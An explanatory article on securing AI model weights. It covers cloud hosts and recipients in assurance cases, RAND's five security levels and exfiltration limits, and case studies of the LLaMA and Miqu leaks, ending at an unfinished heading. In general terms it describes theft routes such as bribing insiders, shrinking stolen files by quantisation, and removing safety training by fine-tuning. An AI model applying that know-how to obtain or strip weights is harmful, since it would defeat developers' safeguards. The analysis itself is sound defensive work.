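# Cloud hosts, partners and early-access users in claims about AI weight security

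## How a weight-security claim comes to depend on other organisations

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training produces, billions of them in a large model, and they determine what the model can do. They are stored as an ordinary but very large file, and anyone with that file and enough hardware can run the model without its developer. Developers such as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, therefore publish weight-security claims, which are statements about how they guard the file and which kinds of attacker they expect to keep out.

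Few developers can claim that their model weights are secure based only on their own conduct. Cloud companies run many of the machines that store weights, and customers, researchers and governments sometimes receive copies or use a model before its release. Anyone deciding whether to believe the claim then has to ask about these outside parties as well as the developer.

### Why a theft cannot be undone

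Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without paying to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American policy research organisation RAND, gives reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running a finished model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Besides the weights, a thief needs only hardware and the architecture, meaning the layout of the network that the weights fill. RAND considers the architecture harder to secure than the weights, and thinks an attacker might infer it from them anyway.

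The size of model weights is the defender's one natural advantage. Nobody can memorise terabytes or pass them on in conversation, and moving them out of a data centre unnoticed is hard, as *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, points out. But the advantage is smaller than the file size suggests, because a thief could copy each weight at four-bit precision and still have a decent model. RAND adds that a fraction of some models, perhaps a quarter, might be dangerous by itself.

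A developer can't revoke leaked weights the way a company can change leaked passwords. It can sue, ask websites to take the file down or train a successor, but the stolen copy keeps working. By 2024, RAND had counted one certain case (Meta's LLaMA) and one arguable case (a model from the French company Mistral) in which a leading model had leaked irreversibly.

The developer's other safeguards do not help much once the weights are stolen, because most of them are not in the file. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the safeguards for Claude Opus 4. Separate language models screen what users type and what Claude answers, and block a narrow range of material on biological weapons. Slower monitoring systems review the traffic afterwards. Someone running a stolen copy can leave out the screening models, and the developer receives no logs and has no account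 to ban. The stolen copy is still trained to refuse harmful requests, but further training can remove that behaviour. Anthropic writes of the "likely ease of bypassing or removing safeguards via fine-tuning". An argument that a model is safe to deploy because of its filters therefore depends on nobody having stolen the weights.

### Host, recipient, user

Other organisations come into contact with a model in three quite different ways, and they differ mainly in who can touch the weights.

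Atlantic Council's *Securing Cloud Infrastructure for AI* (2026) describes how frontier developers have partnered with cloud providers to get enough computing power. The provider runs the machines, and its services include the layers that allocate processors and oversee the jobs running on them. The developer decides who may use the weights, but the provider's technicians have physical access to the hardware, and its administrators control software that runs beneath the developer's own. Unless a technical barrier prevents it, these staff can in principle reach the weights, and so can anyone who breaches the provider's security or steals an administrator's credentials.

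A recipient gets its own copy of the weights and runs the model independently of the developer. RAND calls this on-premises deployment and lists it among the environments that need protecting. The recipient decides who can access the weights, including its researchers, its system administrators and possibly the staff of a cloud company it rents from. The developer may have no logs from those machines and may first learn of a leak from the internet.

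Users send prompts and receive text through an interface, but they don't receive the model's weights. Only people at the developer and its host can access the weights file directly. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes OpenAI as saying that it serves outsiders through an interface "so the model weights, source code, and other sensitive information remain controlled". The same statement names Microsoft as OpenAI's technology partner, so a developer can restrict users' access and still depend on a host.

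Interface access still leaves some risk. An attacker can use a large number of answers to try to work out the weights (extraction) or to train an imitation of the model (distillation). Researchers with ordinary paid access have recovered one component, the embedding matrix, of several OpenAI models. RAND's experts disagreed about full extraction, with views ranging from very easy to obviously infeasible, which is a good reason not to rely heavily on either view. "Early access" can mean a copy of the model or access through an interface, and a reader can't tell which from the phrase alone.

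### A small assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system has some property. Safety engineers write them for aircraft and nuclear plants. The author divides a main claim into sub-claims, supports each with evidence, and states the assumptions. The format suits weight security because a developer using it has to show what its own evidence does not cover.

Suppose a developer keeps its weights on its own machines, on those of one cloud host, and at one research laboratory that received a copy. The case could look like this:

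- Top claim: criminal groups are unlikely to obtain the weights.
  - Developer branch: they are unlikely to obtain them from the developer's machines or staff.
  - Host branch: they are unlikely to obtain them from the host.
  - Recipient branch: they are unlikely to obtain them from the laboratory.
  - Assumption: no other copies exist.

The assumption should be questioned more than it usually is. RAND lists forgotten copies of the weights as a separate attack route, such as checkpoints left over from training or a temporary copy that a researcher never deleted. It cites a stolen laptop on which a US Department of Veterans Affairs employee had records on 17.5 million people.

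Every copy is complete, so a thief needs only one of them, and the top claim is true only if all the branches are. Put numbers on it, invented ones. Say the chance of theft within a year is 1 per cent at the developer, 1 per cent at the host and 10 per cent at the laboratory. The chance that criminals get the weights from somewhere is then at least 10 per cent, the largest of the three, and at most 12 per cent, their sum. A developer that makes its own machines perfect brings the upper figure down to 11 and does not move the lower one. That is the weakest-branch principle: the top claim can be no stronger than the weakest branch under it. (The risks also pile up as recipients multiply, which matters when a developer hands out many copies.)

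RAND likewise says that if a less secure copy exists, an attacker can steal the weights however good the security is elsewhere, and that spending more against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another. The weak point may also be an organisation that the developer has never heard of. In 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$ broke into Okta, a company that manages logins for other firms. According to RAND, the group got in through one of Okta's vendors, and the breach opened a way into 366 companies. An Okta customer's assurance case would have needed to cover Okta's vendors as well as Okta.

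The host and recipient branches are delegated claims, meaning that their truth depends on another organisation's conduct or controls. They are logically no different from the developer branch, but evidence for them is harder to get. A developer can read its own access logs and hire people to attack its own network, but it usually has no right to do the same at a cloud company or a government laboratory.

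### Five ways to close someone else's branch

The easiest way for a developer to handle a delegated claim is to assume it is true. This can be reasonable, since a large cloud company probably guards its buildings better than a young AI firm could, and RAND accepts this reasoning at its lower security levels. The developer still needs some support for the assumption, such as the host's record against the kind of attacker in question, and has to state it openly so that others can disagree. Nobody is responsible for checking an assumption, so it can become false without anyone noticing and remain in the document.

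A developer can instead cite an audit that the other organisation has passed, usually documented by a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on a service company's controls, or a certificate under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. To support the branch, the audit must have covered the machines that hold the weights, during the period in question, with the relevant attacker in mind. A certificate alone doesn't show any of this. An auditor may confirm that a cloud company follows its access policy without asking whether someone could move a terabyte out through the network that technicians use for maintenance. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, surveys SOC 2, ISO 27001 and several American government standards to find where their assumptions about architecture and visibility fail for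 AI. Somebody would also have to run better audits, and RAND's work on compliance models sketches a government-enforced regime, a programme that authorises developers for federal use, an industry consortium that certifies firms, and self-regulation with closer government help.

Contracts can demand controls that no general standard contains. Anthropic takes this approach for models in other companies' environments, where partners "must implement equivalent security controls", including multi-party code review, protection against insiders, audit logs and penetration tests. This requirement is some evidence that partners protect the weights, but a complete case would also need the signed terms, a right to inspect, and the results of inspections. Anthropic's report gives the requirement in one row of a table, without results for individual partners, and the certifications it lists are Anthropic's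 own.

The terms also have to reach the partner's suppliers. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, ask for security clauses that pass from the main contractor to relevant subcontractors, with checks that extend to a supplier's own suppliers and the firms that supply them. Even under a perfect contract, the developer's remedy comes after a breach and cannot bring the weights back.

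A developer can also narrow the claim to exclude a part that is hard to support. "We do not claim to stop a hostile government" is a scope exclusion, and often an honest one. The developer needs to explain why the excluded attacker does not matter for the claim's purpose. Anthropic's standard excludes state programmes that specifically target the company, as well as some insiders. Anthropic argues that further testing should confirm that the model would add little to these groups' ability to do harm.

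Developers exclude people from a claim by type, but a single theft can involve both people the claim excludes and people it covers. Suppose a developer excludes the host's administrators and keeps criminal groups in scope. If a criminal group bribes an administrator to get the weights, the developer can say the claim has not failed, even though the criminals have the weights. RAND treats bribery and extortion as ordinary attack routes, and notes that the person who takes the money need not know who is paying or why. Excluding insiders therefore weakens a claim about criminals, unless the case explains why criminals could not recruit those insiders.

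The last option is to make the theft technically difficult whatever the other organisation's staff do. One way is to limit outgoing data. RAND describes a server that holds the weights and sends out at most 400 kilobytes an hour, so a terabyte would take about 285 years to leave. If low-precision copying and similar tricks cut the useful size to a tenth, it would still take about 28 years. Anthropic reports a preliminary version of such limits on its own systems. Confidential computing addresses the host's administrators more directly, using hardware meant to stop even a machine's operator from reading the data in use.

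Evidence for a technical barrier consists of a published design, hostile testing by outsiders, and some proof that the machines in use match the design. Thiergart and colleagues propose that buyers test a sample of AI chips before accepting them, partly to check that the host cannot access the chips' memory. Technical barriers can fail through bugs and physical tampering. They can also fail if the host operates the network equipment that enforces the data limit, because the developer is then trusting the host to enforce it.

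### RAND's five security levels

The most widely used yardstick for how secure each organisation needs to be comes from a 2024 RAND report. RAND interviewed more than 30 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry, identified 38 ways to steal weights, and sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill. For each class, the report defines a security level that should stop it and lists measures as a benchmark. RAND says the benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Each higher level requires more of hosts and suppliers.

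| Level | Attackers it should stop | What it asks of hosts and suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Standard cloud data centres are enough |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Standard cloud still satisfies the rule on guarded buildings; the developer reviews the security of vendors and suppliers |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A cloud network dedicated to sensitive data; machines not shared with other organisations; no third-party service with access to the weights; suppliers who could reach sensitive material must match the developer's security |
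| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage, in at least a separate room, which RAND doubts a standard cloud service can provide; no third-party access to the weights |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network or specialised hardware; equipment and software made in-house or by an extremely reliable source |

The example claim about criminal groups belongs at SL3, the level at which ordinary cloud hosting is no longer enough. RAND's example is that weights should be stored on AWS GovCloud, Amazon's separate cloud for government work, and not on the standard service. SL3 also bars any third-party service from having access to the weights. The two rules are compatible only if a host can store the weights without counting as a service with access to them, which depends on what the host's administrators can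 do.

SL3 is also awkward for organisations that receive the weights. It limits the ability to copy the weights to at most 20 people, and requires several people, including a senior executive, to approve each full copy. It also requires every copy to stay inside the access control system. A copy at an outside laboratory meets this condition only if the developer's access controls also apply there.

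RAND's experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and disagreed about details of SL3. They disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5, with some thinking the SL3 measures would stop every attacker and others that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The benchmarks for SL4 and SL5 are therefore much less settled than those for SL1 and SL2.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Later work has extended the five weight levels without revising them. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report from July 2026, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues apply the same method to the know-how behind a model. They count 44 attack routes and define five parallel "insight security levels". A partner that never receives weights can still learn know-how worth stealing, because a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give it away. Limits on outgoing data do little to protect know-how,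 which doesn't have to be moved as a terabyte-sized file, so the report relies mainly on letting each person see only part of it.

Developers do not usually announce which security level they have reached. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a co-leader of the SL5 Task Force guessed that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on parts of SL4. If that was right, most of them could at best barely support a claim to stop criminal groups, even for their own machines.

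Most of the new effort has gone into SL5, which RAND's 2024 report said could not be achieved at the time. Nevo, that report's lead author, proposes a national programme to reach SL5 in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) gives a design for purpose-built facilities that run trained models, using hardware that lets data flow in only one direction. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that includes security staff from AI companies, published the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues in March 2026. The draft aims for readiness by 2028 or 2029. It puts development, training and internal use on a network with no outside connections, and keeps the weights in enclaves within that network, each confined to a single building.

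A developer that built all this would depend far less on an ordinary cloud host and more on chip makers, because the draft requires protections that have to be designed into the chip. The commercial chips it discusses are not designed to withstand physical attack. The developer might also depend on a government, because the Task Force lists as an open question whether a private company can vet its own staff well enough without one.

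## LLaMA in 2023: copies given to approved researchers

In February 2023 Meta began giving copies of its language model LLaMA to outside researchers who had applied for them. About a week later, anyone could download the model online. The leak seems to have started with someone who had received a copy. It is the only leak of a leading model that RAND counted as certain and irreversible.

Meta used a gated release, in which the developer approves applicants individually and gives them the weights under a licence that forbids passing them on. Once applicants have the weights, the developer relies on its choice of people and on their respect for the licence.

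### From the announcement to the torrent

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters (weights). In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), Meta argued that few researchers had full access to large models, which held back work on bias, toxic output and false statements, and that smaller models like these took less computing power to study. Meta chose a noncommercial research licence "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse". It would decide "on a case-by-case basis" whether to grant access to academics, people affiliated with government or civil-society organisations, and industrial laboratories.

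Applicants filled in a Google form. If Meta approved them, it emailed them a link containing a code that unlocked the download, and they pasted the link into a script that fetched the files. The instructions in Meta's *LLaMA* repository on GitHub describe these steps.

The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* reports that somebody posted a torrent of the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board, on 3 March. Torrent users download pieces of a file from one another, so there is no central server to switch off. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* identifies the poster as a user called llamanon and dates the post to Thursday evening Indian time, which was 2 March.

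Somebody then opened a pull request, a proposed change to a project's files, on Meta's repository. The request, titled "save bandwidth by using a torrent to distribute more efficiently", would have added the torrent to the official instructions, and it included a link to Meta's application form. Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine-learning engineer, told The Verge that he had compared the leaked files with the official ones and they matched.

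The torrent also included a file containing the leaker's own signed link, which the leaker had probably not meant to share. Shawn Presser, an independent researcher known online as shawwn (2023), found it when he grew impatient with the slow download and looked through the files that had already arrived. The link still worked, and it fetched the weights directly from Meta's servers at 220 megabytes a second. Presser publicised the link, and Meta disabled it within two hours. He then spent 90 minutes copying the weights to a storage service that doesn't charge for downloads, and pointed his script there instead.

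The four models totaled 219 gigabytes. According to the notes shawwn published with the script, downloading them took 98 minutes on one server, compared with roughly six hours by torrent. Their size offered little protection because Meta had built a system for sending complete copies to outsiders.

Meta tried to contain the copies with copyright claims. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported an early takedown request against one user's repository, and the chief executive of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, warned people against uploading the weights. On 20 March a contractor acting for Meta (2023) sent GitHub a notice about Presser's script, which GitHub applied to 403 repositories, the original and other users' copies. But these repositories held only a script for fetching the weights. Presser had written earlier that month that the torrent "isn't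 going anywhere," and it did not depend on GitHub.

### Who leaked it, and what Meta had checked

The leaker's name is not public. Meta refused to answer The Verge's questions about where the leak came from. Presser doubted that a Meta employee was responsible, and thought the company could identify the leaker by checking the link in the torrent against its list of the links it had sent out. He was guessing at how the approval system worked, though Analytics India Magazine also described the leaker's code as a way to catch leakers.

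Such a match would identify the applicant to whom Meta had sent the link, but not necessarily the leaker, because the link worked for anyone who held it, as Presser had shown by using it himself. The applicant might have posted the weights on purpose, forwarded the email to a colleague, or lost control of a mailbox. A more careful leaker would have left the link out. Since the leaked files matched the official ones, the weights themselves probably carried no recipient watermark, a hidden mark that differs from copy to copy.

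Meta said publicly that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process". That could describe a person who lied on the application form or an approved researcher who passed the file on. The remedies differ, because stricter vetting might have stopped a liar, but a genuine researcher with a good record would have passed almost any check.

The New York Times (2023) reported in December that Meta had released LLaMA to 4,000 researchers outside the company and had soon received more than 100,000 requests. The figure of 4,000 is the best public count of recipients, but the newspaper did not specify how many of them already had their copies when the torrent appeared.

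Even less is public about the vetting. According to an earlier New York Times story, republished by the NZ Herald, people gave Meta an email address and could download the model once the company had vetted them. Meta's announcement lists who was eligible but doesn't explain how the company would confirm that applicants were who they claimed to be. It also sets no conditions on how recipients should store the weights or who else in a laboratory could access them. The weights went to thousands of recipients, far more than the 20 people RAND's later SL3 benchmark would allow to copy them.

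### The odds of at least one leak

Simple arithmetic shows how hard it is to keep a file secret among thousands of people. Suppose that each of n recipients leaks with probability p, and that one recipient's failure has no bearing on another's. Each recipient then keeps the file safe with probability 1 − p, and all of them do so with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − p)^n

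| Recipients | Chance of a leak if p = 1% | if p = 0.1% | if p = 0.01% | p needed to keep the chance at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% | 0.05% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 10% | 0.005% |
| 4,000 | over 99.9% | 98% | 33% | 0.0013% |

If each of 1,000 recipients has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is about 63 per cent. To bring that down to 5 per cent, each recipient's chance of leaking would have to be about one in 20,000, or one in 78,000 if there were 4,000 recipients. No developer could show that its vetting achieves a rate that low, because nobody has handed out enough copies to measure it.

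The LLaMA leak is weak evidence that researchers are careless or dishonest. With 4,000 recipients, there is an even chance of a leak if each has only about a 1 in 5,800 chance of leaking the weights. The weights could therefore have leaked even if Meta had chosen recipients fairly well.

Cutting the number of recipients helps more reliably. At p = 0.1 per cent, a developer that accepts a 5 per cent chance of a leak can have up to 51 recipients. The developer also has to decide what period p covers, because recipients keep their copies. If p is the risk per year, the chance of a leak from the same 51 recipients rises to about 22 per cent over five years, unless they delete the weights and the developer can check that they did.

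Recipients also differ in how likely they are to leak. If 990 careful recipients each leak with probability 0.01 per cent and ten careless ones each leak with probability 5 per cent, the chance of at least one leak is 46 per cent. Without the careless ten, it would be 9 per cent. Vetting therefore reduces the risk considerably if it identifies those ten people. Checking for an academic affiliation probably wouldn't identify them, because careless researchers have one too.

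The formula assumes that recipients leak independently, which is doubtful. They may use the same cloud company or the same vulnerable software, and they may share the belief that the model should be public. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that some shared weakness exists. If it does, each recipient has a 0.91 per cent chance of leaking, and if it doesn't, each has a 0.01 per cent chance. The average is still 0.1 per cent, but the chance of at least one leak among 1,000 recipients is about 19 per cent instead of 63. The chance is lower because correlated leaks bunch together. If the weakness exists, around nine recipients leak, and eight of those leaks make no difference. At the extreme, if the recipients all fail together or not at all, the chance is p, or 0.1 per cent.

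This comparison isn't reassuring, because it holds the average risk fixed, whereas a newly discovered shared weakness normally raises everyone's risk. Correlation also reduces the benefit of having fewer recipients. Going from 1,000 recipients to 100 lowers the chance of a leak from 63 per cent to 10 if the risks are independent, but only from 19 to 7 if they are correlated, because even 100 recipients have a 60 per cent chance of a leak when the shared weakness is present. A developer that doesn't know whether its vetting works faces much the same problem, since a bad vetting process affects every recipient it admits.

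### What people did with the weights

LLaMA was of little use to casual users. It was a raw text-completion model without the further training that makes a chatbot. Stella Biderman, director of the research group EleutherAI, told The Verge that hardware would be the main constraint on using it.

That constraint weakened within days. Users stored the weights at lower precision, which a thief could also do to shrink a stolen file. Presser's notes quote a user who was running the 65-billion-parameter model on a single rented data-centre chip for $1.50 an hour, and Analytics India Magazine reported a version running on a consumer graphics card. AI Scholar's *Open-source AI chatbots are booming* (2023) reports that within weeks developers had versions that fitted on laptops and even on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a credit card. Hugging Face switched to using mainly LLaMA and dropped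 any plan for a successor to BLOOM, the large open model whose development it had led.

GNET (2023), a research network on extremism and technology, found that 4chan users had built extremist chatbots from LLaMA within two weeks of the leak, and took the speed as a warning about later models. But harmful use did not always depend on the leak. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that Alfredo Ortega, a software engineer and 4chan user, turned the 13-billion-parameter version into a chatbot that people prompted into hate speech, and that he noted he had downloaded his copy legitimately.

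Researchers at Stanford University, who also had permission, used LLaMA to build a chatbot called Alpaca and put a demonstration online. One of them got it to explain how to dispose of a body without being caught and to produce comments supporting Hitler's views. The group soon took the demonstration down and held back Alpaca's weights while discussing the matter with Meta.

Stanford's caution shows that, even after a leak, the licence still restrains universities and companies, which have reputations to protect and can be sued. People who mean harm ignore it. In CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, called the result "the worst place of all", with the model still fairly closed to the general public but "accessible to every malicious actor that seeks it out". Biderman argued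 that companies will share less if outsiders don't respect their good-faith attempts to share.

The leak may not have caused much harm, though this is hard to establish. Shortly before The Verge's article, the researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had written that people had long predicted a wave of malicious use of language models, yet there seemed to be no documented cases, leaving aside cheating students and websites full of AI spam. Christopher Manning, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory, told VentureBeat in June that LLaMA was less capable than the largest commercial models and that its release was not "an unacceptable risk". By then a government-backed institute in the United Arab Emirates had released Falcon, a 40-billion-parameter model that Manning considered better, so he thought LLaMA had made little difference to how far such models spread. If the harm was small, that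 was luck, because the restriction to approved researchers would have failed in the same way for a more dangerous model.

### The senators' letter

On 6 June 2023, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the senior Democrat and Republican on the Senate's subcommittee for privacy and technology, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg (U.S. Senate, 2023). They accepted that open models help research and competition, but complained about the "seemingly minimal protections" around LLaMA and wrote that Meta "should have known that LLaMA would be broadly disseminated".

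The letter contains nine questions, some in several parts, with a deadline of 15 June. Those that bear on the security of the weights ask:

- what risk assessment Meta had made, before the release, of the weights reaching people without authorisation
- how many researchers it had approved, and by what criteria it had selected and vetted them
- which technical and administrative safeguards it had put in place against public dissemination, and which others it had considered
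- what it had done since to limit the damage and to track where the model went
- whether it had considered giving researchers an interface, or a restricted environment run by Meta, in place of the weights
- whether it had changed its policy on sharing models.

The remaining questions concern safety training, rules for deciding when a model should stay private, and whether Meta had trained LLaMA on its users' data.

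These are good questions for judging a recipient branch. The one about an interface is probably the most useful, because to answer it the developer has to justify handing over a copy at all. Some research needs the weights, such as work that retrains the model or examines its internal numbers, but a researcher who only wants to measure how often a model produces toxic text can do that by sending prompts.

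Meta appears never to have published a reply. Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat, and at a staff meeting that week he reaffirmed the company's commitment to an "open science-based approach". Six months later, The New York Times reported the figure of 4,000 researchers, along with a partial answer about risk assessment. Citing unnamed people familiar with the discussions, it reported that Meta's legal and policy teams had resisted the release. They warned that people with bad intentions might obtain the technology and that Meta would take the blame. The chief legal officer added that openness could attract regulators. If this account is right, Meta foresaw the risk in general terms and went ahead, but the account does not show whether anyone at the company estimated how likely a leak was.

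### Meta removes the gate

After the leak, a Meta spokesperson told Vice that the company believed its release strategy allowed it to "balance responsibility and openness". A week after the senators' letter, VentureBeat cited a report that Meta was preparing a version of LLaMA for commercial use.

Meta released that version, Llama 2, on 18 July 2023. Businesses as well as researchers could now get the weights by accepting the licence, and Meta no longer judged applicants' research credentials. Fortune (2023) pointed out a clause that shut out the largest competitors by requiring companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission. Meta had outside testers attack the model before release and published an acceptable use policy. In a statement in another Fortune (2023) article, Meta argued that outside developers would "stress test" the models and help find and fix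 problems.

With this change Meta stopped trying to keep the Llama weights from anyone. It no longer claimed to secure the weights of these models, so it had no such claim that could depend on how recipients behaved. To defend a model's safety, Meta had to argue that the model was acceptable in anyone's hands, including those of people who would remove its safety training. That argument could still be wrong for a given model, but a leak would not undermine it.

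The New York Times account suggests that Meta was already leaning towards openness before the leak. Its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, had long argued for making the code public, and Meta released LLaMA despite warnings from its legal and policy teams. The leak probably made wider release easier by showing that the consequences were bearable. In May 2023 Joelle Pineau, who managed Meta's AI research, told MIT Technology Review (2023) that openness was "the right thing to do right now" but that she did not know whether the strategy would last five years. The policy lasted well beyond the period when Meta restricted access to approved researchers, and the last models in the series came out in April 2025. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* describes Llama models as "broadly available" and lists Amazon, Microsoft and Google among the many companies that host them.

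### Two later leaks

In June 2023, Stability AI similarly limited the weights of its image generator SDXL 0.9 to researchers, who requested access through Hugging Face with an academic email address and accepted a research-only licence. The company had already announced that it would publish the finished version, SDXL 1.0, in mid-July.

SDXL files soon appeared without authorization in a Hugging Face repository. In *Legal issue(s)*, a Hugging Face employee, multimodalart, told the repository's owner that Stability AI had complained and that the site would hide the repository until the "leaked model" was removed. The owner deleted the folder. The exchange does not identify the leaker or give the model's version number, so it is better evidence that SDXL leaked than that an approved academic leaked it.

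The leak of Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 seems to have had a different cause. The model appeared on 4chan shortly before Meta published it on 23 July. GenAI360's *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked* describes an accidental leak through a Hugging Face repository and a file of almost 820 gigabytes. NewBeeNLP's *What the Leaked Llama 3.1 405B Reveals About Meta’s Newest LLM* says the repository's owner had apparently failed to make it private in time, and gives the size as about 764 gigabytes, which is the same amount in binary units. Neither is a strong source. If they are right, somebody chose the wrong setting on a host's website, and the leak did not require any recipient to break a promise. The formula for n recipients would then not have predicted the leak, and better vetting would not have prevented it.

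In both cases the developer lost little. Stability AI was weeks from publishing a better version, and Meta lost perhaps a day of secrecy.

### Did Meta want to keep the weights private?

A sceptic could object that Meta never really tried to guard LLaMA. Meta opened its announcement by saying it was "publicly releasing" the model. Guillaume Lample, one of the model's creators, posted the same day that the weights "are open and available", as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *New Facebook/Meta LLMs* (2023). LeCun told The New York Times that "the platform that will win will be the open one". If Meta's aim was to spread the model widely with some legal cover, we can learn little from the leak about a developer that actually tries to keep its weights private.

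Other evidence suggests that Meta did care who had the weights. It said it restricted access partly to prevent misuse. It shut off the leaked link within two hours in the middle of the night, and it was still sending copyright notices more than two weeks later. Meta most likely wanted many researchers to have the model and also wanted to decide who they were, but didn't value that control enough to give up much for it.

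The mixed message may have made a leak more likely. Presser reasoned that Meta would damage its standing among researchers if it pursued people for using what it advertised as open source, and he mirrored the files. The leaker may have thought the same way. A laboratory that received weights under a contract, with a warning that the model could help someone build a weapon, would have stronger reasons to be careful.

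The objection does show that the leak rate among Meta's 4,000 researchers is not a sound estimate for five laboratories that a developer has chosen and inspected. The same goes for SDXL 0.9 and Llama 3.1, whose developers were about to publish anyway. But the arithmetic still applies to every developer that hands out copies, and Meta's takedown notices would have been just as useless against the torrent if the company had guarded the weights more carefully beforehand.

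A developer with five well-chosen recipients still has to show that p is low for them. If each has a 1 per cent chance of leaking the model in a given year, the chance of a leak is about 5 per cent a year, which might be tolerable for some models. A clean record can't establish that 1 per cent rate, because the developer would need about 300 recipient-years without a leak to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is no higher, and five laboratories would take 60 years to supply them. The evidence has to come from the recipients' controls: who can reach the file, what the machines log, how much data can leave the network, and whether the developer has the right to check.

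## Miqu in 2024: a copy given to an early-access customer

Mistral, a French AI developer, made a model for what it called "a few selected customers", far fewer than the thousands who received LLaMA from Meta. In January 2024, an employee of one of those customers leaked the model. RAND's count of irreversible leaks includes this leak as the one arguable case.

### From "miqu-1-70b" to Mistral

On or about 28 January, a user called miqudev uploaded files named "miqu-1-70b" to Hugging Face. VentureBeat reported that an anonymous user, possibly the same person, posted a link on 4chan that day. The uploader explained very little. The original description, in Hugging Face's *Create README.md*, called it the "first model in the potential series" and gave its prompt format, the set of markers that separates a user's messages from the model's answers, as Mistral's. Models work best with the format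 they were trained on, so this was the first clue to the model's origin.

Users found other clues to the model's origin. Maxime Labonne, a machine-learning scientist at JP Morgan, wondered whether "miqu" stood for "MIstral QUantized". Second State, a company that makes software for running models, quoted a user whose tests put miqu just behind Mistral Medium, a closed model that customers reached through Mistral's interface, on a conversation benchmark. Some people suspected a publicity stunt because Mistral had released a model in December 2023 by posting a torrent link without any explanation, as the programmer Simon Willison described in *Mixtral of experts*.

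Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed the leak on 31 January. In a post that TechBriefly (2024) reproduced, he blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers", who had leaked a quantised and watermarked version of an old model. Mistral had built the model by retraining Meta's Llama 2 so that it could start work with customers quickly, and had finished the main training on the day it released Mistral 7B, its first language model, in September 2023.

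Mensch proposed an edit to the description on miqudev's page, *miqu-1-70b*, rather than asking Hugging Face to remove the files. The page's history shows that the edit was titled "Might consider attribution" and that miqudev accepted it. One user called for removal out of respect for Mistral's contributions to open models, but people replying in the Hugging Face discussion *Ethical issue(s)* promised to upload the files again or share them by torrent. About a year later, miqudev's page still offered all the files.

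Mensch did not name the customer, and neither did the press. No lawsuit, cancelled contract or dismissal appears to be on the public record. Mistral may have dealt with the customer privately, but other customers' employees would not have heard about it.

### A 70-billion-weight model on a memory stick

Developers normally store each weight in 16 bits, or two bytes, so a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes. Quantisation reduces the number of bits per weight. At an average of 5.5 bits, the same model takes up about 48 gigabytes.

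The software typically divides the weights into small blocks and rounds each weight to the nearest of a few evenly spaced levels. Four bits allow 16 levels. If a block's levels run from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, the software stores a weight of 0.3337 as 0.3, and rounding changes no weight in that range by more than 0.05. A fifth bit doubles the number of levels and halves the largest error. Models still work fairly well after rounding because each step of their calculation adds up thousands of weighted numbers, so the rounding errors partly cancel.

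The uploader posted three versions. The table compares their sizes with the full-precision size. The last column assumes a connection of 100 megabits a second.

| Version | Size | Bits per weight | Time to upload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit (calculated) | 140 GB | 16 | 3 hours 7 minutes |
| "5-bit" file | 48.8 GB | 5.6 | 1 hour 5 minutes |
| "4-bit" file | 41.4 GB | 4.7 | 55 minutes |
| "2-bit" file | 25.5 GB | 2.9 | 34 minutes |

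The real figures are higher than the labels because each block also stores its own scale and the format keeps some of the more sensitive weights at higher precision.

The largest of the three files fits on a 64-gigabyte memory stick. An alarm that trips when someone copies 100 gigabytes would miss any one of them, and a cap on outgoing data would delay a thief only about a third as long as it would with the full model. A customer that wants to run a model on modest hardware has good reason to want a quantised copy, but that copy is also easier to take.

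People built on the model despite the compression. A user called 152334H converted the 5-bit file back to 16 bits, the form that ordinary training software expects. The conversion stores the rounded numbers in a longer format but can't restore the lost detail. On its page *miqu-1-70b-sf*, the commercial host Featherless still lists the result's average score as 76.59 on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of six standard tests. Another user trained the converted model further, according to Hugging Face's *Senku 70B Full 4.0bpw h6 exl2*. Hugging Face's *miquliz 120b GGUF* describes a larger model that alternates blocks of Miqu's layers with blocks from a different model, and credits "leaked model" among its sources.

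### Writing the recipient into the weights

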